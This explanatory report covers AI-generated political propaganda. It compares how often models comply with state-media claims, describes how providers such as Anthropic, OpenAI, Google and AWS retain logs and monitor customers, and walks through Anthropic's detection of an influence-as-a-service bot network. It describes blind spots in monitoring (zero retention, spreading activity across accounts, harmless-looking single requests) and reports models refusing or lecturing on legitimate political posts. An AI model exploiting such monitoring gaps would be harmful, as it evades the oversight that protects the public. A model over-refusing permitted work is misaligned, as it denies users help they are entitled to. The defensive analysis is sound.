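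Only three models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, explicitly refused more than 10% of the prompts in either half. These three were also inconsistent. They refused more often when the prompt asked for a right-wing persona rather than a left-wing one, when the target was a Labour politician rather than a Conservative, and when the target was a woman. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some of a separate set of 50 ordinary questions about elections. All of these models are now obsolete, but uneven and excessive refusal have remained problems for later tests.

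*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), published in April 2026 by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, reports the share of prompts that produced misinformation in breach of policy for eight newer models. The share was 5.75% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 17% for GPT-5, 34.25% for Grok 4 Fast, 47.25% for Mistral Medium, 60.75% for Qwen3, 71.25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.25% for DeepSeek-R1 and 80% for an open-weight model whose safety training somebody had deliberately removed. The paper gives separate figures on politics for five of the models: 6% for Claude, 19% for GPT-5, 75% for Gemini, 78% for DeepSeek and 88% for the altered model.

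These percentages combine plain requests with deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. Plain requests succeeded only 12% of the time, so the combined figures describe a determined attacker better than a casual one. The paper doesn't report how many prompts were used, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret, but the gap between 6% and 75% is too large for this to matter much.

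Quelle and colleagues ran the most informative recent test, in July 2026. Every week their system collects about a million items from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, and picks out 50 new claims that would do serious harm if people believed them. The researchers ask 17 models from eight providers to write a social media post promoting each claim, wording the request four ways. A separate model, which agreed with human judges 92.3% of the time, judges the results. A model "complies" if its post repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse.

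The researchers then repeated the exercise with 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-founded statements critical of China. These controls distinguish a model that recognises propaganda from one that avoids politics altogether.

| Model | Complied on state-media claims | Complied on uncontroversial facts | Complied on facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
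| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score on propaganda, partly because it is wary of political posts in general. It often added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics to harmless posts, which the judge counted as watering them down. Kimi K3 treated well-documented facts about China much as it treated state propaganda, although it looks fairly safe in the first column. Ministral 14B wrote almost anything. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post every time, but in about a third of its answers to the state-media claims it removed most or all of what made the claim harmful.

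A high compliance rate in this test is not always a failure, because the prompts never mention deception and some state-media claims are slanted opinions or predictions that no one can prove false. An ordinary user who believes such a claim can legitimately post about it. The test also covers only English. Quelle and colleagues expect compliance to be higher in other languages, which would matter in a case like Takaichi's, where the audience was Japanese.

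Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports much better figures. The company gave its models 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Their scores fell to 94% and 90%, respectively, in simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. These conversations are closer to what operators do, so the lower scores are the better guide. Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole campaign on their own. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards on. When Anthropic removed the safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, which was unreleased at the time, completed more than half of the tasks.

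A model that refuses to endorse a falsehood may still write one on request. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots with leading questions based on false election claims, much like those a suspicious voter might ask. No model affirmed the claims more than 4% of the time in English. One of the six, DeepSeek V4 Pro, complied with 62% of the requests for propaganda posts in the test by Quelle and colleagues. The two tests used different claims, but the gap is too large to be explained by that alone. A provider can therefore learn little from good results on voters' questions about how useful its model would be to an operator.

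Health disinformation may be easier for models to recognise than political disinformation. Modi (2026) tried to get health disinformation from six consumer chatbots, and Claude and ChatGPT resisted every attempt. Doctors and regulators have settled many of the relevant facts, so a model can recognise a dangerous falsehood from its content. There are no comparable settled facts for checking a comment that calls a prime minister a warmonger.

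### Where providers draw the line on politics

Besides deception, OpenAI's rules forbid "scaled campaign messaging", which means producing or distributing material in bulk for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows a campaign to summarise polls, write internal memos or draft a speech for someone to deliver, but not to generate emails, social media posts or messages tailored to particular groups of voters, even if staff review each one before it goes out. The rules apply to every user, whether or not they work for a campaign. OpenAI says the rules are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. According to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the ban includes images and video, and OpenAI also refuses to carry political advertising.

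Anthropic puts more weight on deception. Its April update bars users from running deceptive political campaigns, creating fake content to influence political discourse or spreading misleading information about voting. But in its test, the company counts requests to create campaign content as legitimate. A candidate who asked for an honest email to 10,000 supporters would therefore break OpenAI's rules but apparently not Anthropic's. Other companies have been less explicit. Google's elections page mentions generative AI, but as of June 2026 no other major platform had published a statement on its use in that year's US midterms, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026).

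OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce because a provider can see bulk production on its own servers but usually can't see whether someone will post the results under false names. However, the anti-Takaichi campaign included complaints about tariffs and living costs, and such comments would not obviously count as campaign messaging if they mentioned no candidate or party. OpenAI would then have to rely on its separate rules against deception.

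The rule also stops a great deal of lawful speech. De la Fuente and colleagues note that political campaigns increasingly use AI for research and producing content. If one party used it more than its rivals did, a ban on scaled messaging would restrict that party more, even though its wording is neutral. Allowing such messaging also has a drawback, because an operator posing as an American campaign group would make the same requests as a real one.

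I think the best argument for OpenAI's caution is that a provider cannot easily check which group it is dealing with. The argument against it is that a first-time candidate with no staff loses one of the few cheap ways to reach voters, while campaigns with money can still hire writers and designers.

### Persuasion and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI used to test models for persuasion before release under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses severe dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would instead handle the risk through its terms of service, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring use of its models after release.

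Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake because models were becoming so persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that it ignored people especially easy to influence, such as children. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought the change reasonable. He argued that persuasion is hard to measure before release and much less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

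The anonymous researcher has the stronger case on influence operations. Testing a model's persuasiveness in a laboratory would not have identified the Takaichi plan, and OpenAI's investigators have found that the reach of AI-written material depends more on the popularity of the accounts that post it than on the use of AI. But without a test before release, a provider may not discover that a new model is unusually persuasive until operators have started using it. The change also makes the provider rely more on monitoring, so the privacy of ordinary users depends more on how the provider monitors them.

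### Refusing too much and too little

Even a fairly accurate model will block many more legitimate requests than operators' requests, because operators are rare. Suppose operators make 100 of every 100,000 requests for a political post. In the test by Quelle and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 complied with 10% of the state-media claims and 72% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would block 90 of the operators' requests and about 28,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 310 legitimate requests for each operator request. GPT-5.6 Sol would block only 56 of the operators' requests but about 5,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 90 for each operator request.

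The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and a harmless post with a lecture attached is more a nuisance than a refusal. But the calculation shows why a provider might reasonably accept a worse score on propaganda. A paid operator with a deadline can also try another model after a refusal, as the people who made the anti-Takaichi memes seem to have done, while a volunteer who wants help with a leaflet may give up.

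Providers have options between full compliance and refusal. Since October 2026 OpenAI's image tools have turned requests for pictures of election interference into cartoons, which leaves room for satire and makes the result harder to pass off as a photograph. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar with text when it softened posts. An operator can still publish a softened post, though, and an honest user may resent a model that quietly changes their argument. It would be better for the model to tell the user what it has left out.

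Refusals are most useful against obviously deceptive requests that very few legitimate users would make, such as a plan to email politicians while posing as foreign residents. A model that was strict about single comments, translations and edits would mostly refuse ordinary political writing, so for these the provider has to rely on watching accounts over time.

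## A proposal for monitoring the customers of AI services

In 2020, hosted AI mostly meant services that recognised faces, translated text or read it aloud. A business could sign up in a few clicks and build one into its own product, and the provider seldom asked what the product was for. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the University of Cambridge, proposed that providers look for misuse in the pattern of each customer's requests. This would be a separate defence from identity checks, which happen before a customer starts using the service, and refusals, which each concern a single request. The paper did not test the idea, but it explained how monitoring could work and why a provider might not want it.

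### What a provider could look at

Providers already keep some usage records for billing. To charge for image recognition, for example, a provider must count the images and the services it applied to each one. Javadi and colleagues suggested building on these records. Metadata covers when a request arrived, which network address it came from, how large it was and how much computing it took. The inputs and outputs reveal much more. Processing also creates by-products, such as the numerical encoding of a face that a service computes to compare it with other faces. The provider can derive further data from all this, such as a profile of how a customer normally uses the service.

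The design has three parts. An operational monitor collects data the provider already needs for billing and performance. An audit informer combines this with any extra data and prepares it for analysis. A misuse detector then searches the result for "misuse indicators", or warning signs, and if it finds any, raises an alert, which justifies only further investigation.

Some warning signs are specific to one service, because the provider can foresee how people might abuse it. For face recognition, the concern in the proposal was surveillance. A very high rate of requests, or a large number of faces in each image, might mean that a customer is watching a whole population. Repeated searches for the same face suggest that the customer is tracking somebody. A customer who looks for both faces and placards in images may be screening a protest. Microsoft already limited the request rate of its face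 service, and Amazon detected no more than 100 faces in an image, though it was unclear whether Amazon did so to prevent surveillance.

General warning signs are meant to catch abuses that nobody foresaw. The provider compares a customer's use with the same customer's past use, or with what other customers do, and investigates large differences. Security teams use the same method to find intruders on a network. The method depends on most customers behaving properly, which is a reasonable assumption. But it can miss an operator who generates propaganda from the first day, because there is no earlier legitimate use for comparison, or one who spreads the work over 50 accounts, because each account may look like an ordinary customer's.

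### A worked example with text

Suppose an API customer requests 2,000 comments a day about a planned wind farm, each under 40 words. The instructions rotate among 25 invented residents who all oppose the wind farm, including a retired bus driver and a student nurse.

The metadata would show a steady stream of short requests, like those sent to a customer-service chatbot. The inputs would contain the invented residents, and the outputs would show that they all agree. As a by-product, the provider could compute an embedding of each comment, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings are roughly equivalent to face encodings, and software could use them to find that thousands of differently worded comments make the same few points. The derived profile would record that the comments use 25 voices but all address one subject and take the same side.

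Warning signs specific to text might include instructions to hide that one writer produced everything, or requests for replies to strangers' posts that the customer has pasted in. A more general sign would be a customer suddenly switching to local politics after a year of translating product listings.

All of this could have an innocent explanation. A game studio might need fictional townspeople who complain about a wind farm, and a company might need fake comments to train its moderation software. A campaign group might have made a tool that helps residents put their objections into words, in which case the voices would be real. Quelle and colleagues' refusal test, which repeatedly asked models for posts promoting state propaganda, would look more suspicious than any of these.

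One solution is to ask customers what they are doing. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Google may email a customer to find this out when their use breaks its rules, and it closes accounts only as a last resort. A real game studio, for example, can point to its game. Someone running an influence operation can invent a studio, but then has to keep that story consistent with the requests they send to the model.

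Questioning customers takes staff time, so the provider has to narrow the list first. Suppose that 20 of its 100,000 API customers run influence operations, and that a rule based only on volume flags 3,000 customers, including 15 of the 20. Only one in 200 flagged accounts then belongs to an operator. Suppose a second rule, based on the text, clears 98% of the innocent flagged accounts and keeps 12 of the 15 operators. That leaves staff about 72 accounts to review, one in six of which belongs to an operator. These figures are invented, but they show that monitoring is awkward because the provider has to analyse what thousands of customers wrote to avoid wrongly suspecting them.

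### Why a provider might prefer not to look

Customers may object to monitoring because their requests contain trade secrets or other sensitive material. Javadi and colleagues also identified two legal problems under European law as it stood in 2020.

The first problem was data protection. A provider that monitors customers decides why and how to process their data, which probably makes it fully responsible for complying with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation is strictest about certain kinds of personal data, including political opinions. Javadi and colleagues thought a provider would probably need people's explicit consent before processing these. But the provider can't ask people it hasn't identified, and it may have to process the data to identify them. Aggregate figures, such as the number of requests per hour, are much less likely to count as personal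 data but are also less informative.

The other problem was liability. The EU's E-Commerce Directive protected companies that passively stored other people's material, as long as they didn't know it was illegal or removed it quickly once they knew. It was uncertain whether AI providers qualified, because they do far more than store things. If they did, they might lose the protection by actively monitoring their customers, so a provider might prefer to "play dumb". This incentive is probably weaker for influence operations than for some other abuses, since a comment against a wind farm is usually legal even if its author is invented.

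### Why it might look anyway

A provider's reputation suffers if a scandalous product turns out to run on its model. The provider also can't enforce its terms of service without some idea of what customers are doing. Javadi and colleagues added that providers profit from selling powerful tools cheaply to almost anyone, and play a more direct part in what customers build than a company that only rents out servers.

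They also expected that the law might one day require monitoring. Such a law could solve the consent problem, because the GDPR allows sensitive data to be processed for reasons of substantial public interest if a law provides suitable safeguards. A legal duty can also override a promise of confidentiality. For example, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that the company will not keep their prompts or answers, but makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, because the law requires the company to report them.

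### What providers keep in 2026

How much the developer of a model can see now depends largely on how the customer gets access to it.

| How the customer gets the model | Who holds the prompts | What the developer cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with standard logging | The developer, usually for a month or two | Older activity, unless something flagged it in time |
| Directly, with zero retention | Nobody, unless the customer keeps a copy | Patterns that appear only across many requests |
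| Directly, with logs in the customer's own storage | The customer, though the developer's automated systems can analyse them | The text, even after an alert |
| Through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud | The cloud company, or nobody | The prompts and answers |
| Inside another company's product | It depends on that company's arrangement | Usually, which end user wrote what |

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days. The logs can include prompts and answers, and OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. Google keeps the prompts and outputs of its Gemini API for 55 days, and authorised employees may read those that its automated systems flag. A month of logs would easily reveal the wind farm campaign. They would be less useful against an operator who spends a year building a few personas, unless something draws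 attention to the account early.

Many business customers can get this logging reduced. OpenAI offers approved API customers two options, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention, which both keep nearly all of the customer's text out of the logs. The customer is then responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can withdraw these options for particular models and customers to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read what its classifiers flag.

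Google keeps flagged prompts from its cloud platform for up to 90 days, at least for models it does not class as frontier or advanced, but customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt. Microsoft offers reduced monitoring only to customers managed by one of its account teams or in an eligible programme.

These conditions favour large, established companies, which are less likely to be running a propaganda campaign than anonymous newcomers are. But they also make small customers much less likely to get confidentiality, even though a two-person newsroom, for example, may need it as much as a bank does.

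Even with zero retention, classifiers can score each request as it arrives, and Anthropic keeps the scores. This works against requests that are harmful in themselves. In the wind farm example, however, each request is harmless on its own, and a provider that discards each comment after scoring it can't count how many voices the comments are written in.

### Anthropic's retention rule and the compromise

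In 2026, Anthropic decided that zero retention was too risky for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Since 9 June, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for customers that previously had zero retention. Staff cannot normally read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations when, for example, an automated system flags them. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

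Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow, according to a company report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A consultant quoted in Forlini's *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (2026) said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction".

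Both companies then developed a compromise in which software examines the logs over time but the provider's staff never see the text. OpenAI announced its version, Private Safety Processing, in August. The customer can keep the logs on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store them encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert and can act on it. Javadi and colleagues had called for research into monitoring methods that better protect privacy, and the compromise is a serious attempt at one.

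Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the alerts contain neither prompts nor responses.

Alerting the customer makes sense if a thief is using a bank's stolen password, or if an AI agent has exceeded its instructions. It makes much less sense if the customer is running the influence operation, because the alert then goes to the perpetrator. Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, including this customer's, but OpenAI's arrangement seems better suited to this case. Neither company designed its system mainly to detect propaganda. Anthropic names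 cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials as targets, and the example OpenAI gave reporters was about hacking.

The retention rule also covers only the most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that customers eligible for zero retention can keep it on earlier models, which can easily write short comments.

### Models inside other companies' services

Customers can also use a model without dealing with its developer. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in a service called Foundry and does not give OpenAI access to customers' prompts or answers. Microsoft monitors for abuse itself, and when its software detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, first by AI and then, if necessary, by authorised employees. If a customer is approved for reduced monitoring, Microsoft does not store their prompts and answers for this purpose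 or have employees review them, although automated checks may continue. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a similar service, Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS runs each model in accounts the developer can't enter. When Claude Fable 5 became available on Bedrock in June 2026, AWS told customers to choose a setting that let AWS share their data with the developer. AWS has since replaced this arrangement. It now does any human review itself, according to its *Data retention*.

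How much customer traffic AWS stores depends on the model. It stores all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, unless the customer has an exemption. For most OpenAI models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it stores only what a classifier has flagged, and customers can ask for an exemption from that too. For Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's retention rule doesn't cover, AWS stores nothing, regardless of the customer's settings. An influence operation that used that model through Bedrock would therefore leave no stored conversations for AWS or Anthropic to investigate.

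These arrangements also split the evidence of a campaign between providers. If an operator plans a campaign in ChatGPT and generates the comments through Bedrock, OpenAI can see only the plan and AWS can see at most the comments.

Monitoring by account also works poorly when the customer has built the model into its own product. An influence operator who generates 1% of a popular writing assistant's traffic will barely affect the account's profile. The company that sells the assistant is better placed to notice, and both OpenAI (for customers with reduced logging) and AWS make customers responsible for their end users. But a small software company may have no investigators. Anthropic also lets certain products built on Claude offer zero retention to their own business customers, so the text may be gone before anyone has looked for a pattern.

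### Confidential use and inspection

The case for confidentiality is strongest where customers handle other people's secrets. Many of the companies that Anthropic consulted work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and even a careful outsider's review could break those rules. Other customers worry about their own secrets. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned that companies that use AI give up knowledge as well as money, although OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data. An opposition party also has good reason to keep its strategy off someone else's servers, where a hacker or a court order might reach it.

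Strict retention may also drive customers away, so a provider that insisted on reading everything could end up with less activity to monitor. Forlini found companies considering open-weight models that they could run themselves, despite the extra work and weaker performance.

The case for inspection is unusually strong for influence operations, because investigators need the text to find out what happened next. An alert with only a category and severity would not have included the hashtag OpenAI used to find the posts against Sanae Takaichi. Human review also helps innocent customers, since a person who reads the wind farm comments may realise they are part of a game. Under OpenAI's confidential system, the customer can choose to share the text to appeal.

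Providers should offer confidentiality to customers whose identity and business they have checked, and keep ordinary logs for everyone else. Current practice is fairly close to this, though it relies too much on a customer's size. Confidentiality also affects what the public learns about influence operations. The operators in the Burke Institute and Takaichi cases used ChatGPT itself, and Axios notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to its consumer plans. OpenAI would be much less likely to find similar operators using a business account with zero retention, so a shortage of published cases from such accounts is weak evidence that there are none.

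## Finding a network of a hundred bot accounts run with Claude

By 2025 Anthropic was looking for misuse in patterns of requests, much as the Cambridge researchers had proposed. Its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes an operator who used Claude to run more than a hundred fake accounts on X and Facebook, apparently for paying clients in several countries. Anthropic called the business "influence-as-a-service".

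### How the network worked

Operators have long used software to post from many accounts at once. This one also used Claude to decide what the accounts should do. Each account had a persona with its own political leanings. When a real user posted something, Claude chose whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, depending on the client's aims. Claude also wrote the comments, in the persona's voice and native language, and prompts for two image generators.

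"Ignore" may have been the most useful of the four options. Real people scroll past most posts, so an account that reacts to every post about a minister it supports soon looks automated. According to The Hacker News (2025), the operator also instructed the accounts to answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm.

The operator stored the personas as records in JSON, a text format that software can easily read and update. The records tracked each persona's characteristics, past interactions and political themes. This kept each persona consistent across platforms and let the operator update many personas together.

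Anthropic identified at least four campaigns. The accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a better place for business than an over-regulated Europe, and discussed energy security with Europeans and cultural identity with Iranians. They also supported certain Albanian figures, criticised opposition politicians in a European country that Anthropic did not name, and praised development projects and politicians in Kenya. Anthropic thought the operation resembled state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm who had paid for it.

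The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, and none of their content went viral. Anthropic did not report how many of those users replied or even noticed, so that number does not measure the accounts' influence. The personas mostly expressed moderate views and aimed to stay active for a long time rather than go viral, so the lack of a viral post is weak evidence that they failed.

### Classifiers and their blind spot

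Suppose the operator's software sends Claude a description of a pro-government shopkeeper in Nairobi and a stranger's post about a new road, then asks whether the shopkeeper would like, share, comment on or ignore the post. This request looks harmless on its own, and becomes suspicious only when someone sends thousands of similar ones, for a hundred personas, about posts by real people.

The first automated check on such a request is a set of classifiers. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), each is a version of Claude given special instructions or further training to look for a particular kind of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation.

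This kind of classifier reduces each exchange to a score. A provider can count how often a user's exchanges score badly, but that count misses a user whose exchanges each look harmless. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a single click looks the same in both cases.

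Classifiers also make ordinary mistakes. When Anthropic's researchers checked theirs in 2024, the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV, probably because CVs contain a lot of personal information. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit material. The researchers did not report a similar test for propaganda, but a weakness with translation would matter there too, because operators often ask for translations.

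### Clio: grouping conversations by topic

The researchers made these checks with Clio, a system that groups large numbers of conversations so that staff can see how people use Claude without reading what each person wrote. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works.

A model summarises each conversation by answering a fixed question, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software then turns each summary into an embedding and groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard method. K-means starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing.

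Next, a model reads a sample of summaries from each group, or cluster, and gives the cluster a title and a description. The system then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad heading such as writing assistance and work down to much narrower ones.

Clio might summarise one of the bot network's requests as choosing a persona's reaction to a post about Kenyan politics, and another as choosing a persona's reaction to a post about European energy. The personas, languages and subjects would differ, but the summaries would describe the same odd task, so Clio would probably place them close together. A search for repeated phrases could easily miss the connection.

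Clio had already found similar networks. In one cluster, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them to produce spam, and banned them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on 20 known topics. It sorted 94% of them correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about 18 kinds of worrying subject, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to discuss such material, which also made the artificial conversations less realistic. Neither figure measures how well Clio can tell an operator from an innocent user, because it could sort every conversation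 about Kenyan politics by topic without revealing which ones came from fake voters.

Cost is a smaller problem. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. A provider with a billion conversations a day would spend almost half a million dollars daily to process them all at that rate, so it makes sense to use samples. But sampling hides small operations. If the provider samples one conversation in a hundred, only about five of an operator's 500 conversations will be included, which may be too few to form a cluster. The researchers acknowledged that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour.

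### What Clio reveals about individuals

Clio has four privacy protections when it is used for research on how people use Claude. A model omits private information from each conversation summary and each cluster description. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any remaining cluster whose description contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, the final output contained no clusters with private data.

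These protections might not hold. The researchers warned that private details could get through if several stages failed in the same way, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from a system like Clio.

When Anthropic uses Clio to find misuse, however, it switches off the last two protections and allows a small number of authorised staff to trace the results to individual accounts. This is hard to avoid, because if a single customer ran the entire bot network from one account, the rule against small clusters would delete the cluster investigators needed. Clio can protect privacy quite well when a provider wants to know what people in general are doing, but to ban someone, the provider has to find out who they are. These searches don't cover customers with zero-retention agreements.

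The provider's rules also affect what the search finds. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and then ran Clio on them. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules then prohibited. The system could find covert operators, but it mainly caught people doing work that was not necessarily deceptive and that Anthropic now appears to allow.

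### Hierarchical summarisation: judging a user's activity as a whole

Anthropic uses Clio to look across many users and hierarchical summarisation to examine one user in depth. It developed hierarchical summarisation to monitor a version of Claude, launched in October 2024, that could operate a computer. A model first condenses each exchange, which may be as long as a book, into a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). The summary covers what the user seemed to want and whether the exchange had real-world effects.

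In the second stage, a model reads the summaries together, usually all those for a single user, which is possible even with hundreds of them because they are so short. It writes a report on the overall pattern, with references to typical exchanges, and assigns a level of harm that determines whether a person should look at the case. For the bot network, the model could report that the user was managing a hundred invented people and having them respond to real ones, which no individual summary would show.

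The model has instructions to flag a list of harms, along with any other activity that is obviously harmful. It has flagged unlisted harm at least once, when it caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Sumers and colleagues kept the exact instructions secret because a user who knew them might be able to write requests that mislead the summariser.

Members of Anthropic's safety team compared a varied set of first-stage summaries with the original exchanges. Counting summaries with minor flaws, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether harm had occurred. These figures do not cover the second stage, where the model has to infer what somebody is trying to do. Sumers and colleagues gave no figure for these broader reports, which they said were harder to measure but found highly reliable in practice.

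The reviewers start with the report on the user. If they agree that the user's activity looks suspicious, they read the exchanges the report refers to and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The random sample matters because a model that has misunderstood a game or a research project may pick out the examples that support its mistake. Even so, a reviewer who has just read an accusation may find it hard to look at the evidence with an open mind.

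### From suspicion to a ban

*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's safeguards team as including specialists in policy, enforcement, data science and threat intelligence. In the influence-as-a-service case, Anthropic said that Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers together helped its investigators detect, examine and ban the accounts. The case is evidence that this combination can work, but Anthropic did not disclose which tool first raised suspicion, so it is unclear whether any one of them would have been enough.

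The ban ended the operator's access to Claude through those accounts. Only X and Facebook could remove the hundred personas, and the operator still had the JSON records and could try them with another model. Anthropic used what it had learned to improve its other controls, to catch similar activity sooner. In principle, this turns a slow investigation into a quick automated check. The check will work best against operators who keep their old habits, and it may also catch innocent customers whose software works similarly.

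### Why a good test still accuses the wrong people

The rarity of operators also causes problems when a provider screens all its users, even with an excellent test. Suppose a provider has 1.2 billion users, of whom 10,000 run influence operations, and a test that catches 90% of the operators and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The test will find 9,000 operators and raise about 1.2 million false alarms, so only about one in 134 flagged users is an operator.

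Suppose the provider then applies a second, independent test to everyone the first one flagged. This test flags 90% of the operators and 1% of the innocent users in that group.

| | Operators flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flagged users who are operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 9,000 | about 1,200,000 | 0.7% |
| After the second test | 8,100 | about 12,000 | 40% |

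The second test misses another 900 operators but makes human review possible. At ten minutes per account, about 100 people would need a year to review the first list, while two people could review the second in less than a year.

As with other layers of defence, the improvement depends on the tests making different mistakes. Suppose the second test uses the same text as the first and wrongly flags 20% of the innocent users the first one flagged, instead of 1%. The provider would then have 240,000 innocent users on its list, and only about one flagged user in 31 would be an operator. Checking whether the text has appeared under false names on social media would probably help much more than adding another classifier.

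Banning accounts automatically after the first test would be indefensible, because it would remove 1.2 million innocent people along with 9,000 operators. After the second test, a ban would still be wrong more often than right. At that point a provider should have a person review the account, or limit its use in the meantime. Tamkin and colleagues took a similar view and reported that Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically based on Clio's clusters alone. Automatic bans are easier to justify when the evidence is very specific, such as when a banned operator's unusual software reappears under a new account.

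### Bans and appeals in practice

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. That is about 63,000 a day, far too many for people to have investigated each one in the way described above. The total covers every kind of violation, including opening an account from an unsupported country, and Anthropic doesn't report how many bans concerned influence operations.

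| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Overturned as a share of appeals | 4% | 11% |

The earlier figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). In both periods, about 3% of bans led to an appeal. The share of appeals that succeeded more than doubled, possibly because Anthropic was making more mistakes, its reviewers had become more generous, or people with stronger cases were appealing.

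The number of wrongful bans is hard to work out from this. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, but some innocent people presumably never appealed. If the 11% rate applied to everyone it banned, 1.2 million bans would have been wrongful. That is probably too high, because innocent people are more likely to appeal than spammers are. A provider could get a much better estimate by having staff review a random sample of all bans, appealed or not, and could then publish the result.

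Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that users can appeal a ban by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. People banned from a consumer account for breaking the usage policy can still export their data. But someone wrongly suspected of running fake personas needs to know what looked suspicious before they can explain it. Anthropic has a reason not to tell them, since a real operator would use the same information to avoid detection.

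A fair compromise would be to tell users the type of violation and when it occurred, but not the exact signals used to detect it. A game developer who learned that the problem was "coordinated fake accounts" in March could probably guess which project had caused it, while a bot network operator would learn little beyond what they already knew from the ban.

### Nine operations in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine more influence operations among the cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The conclusions about who ran them are Anthropic's own, and its confidence in them varies.

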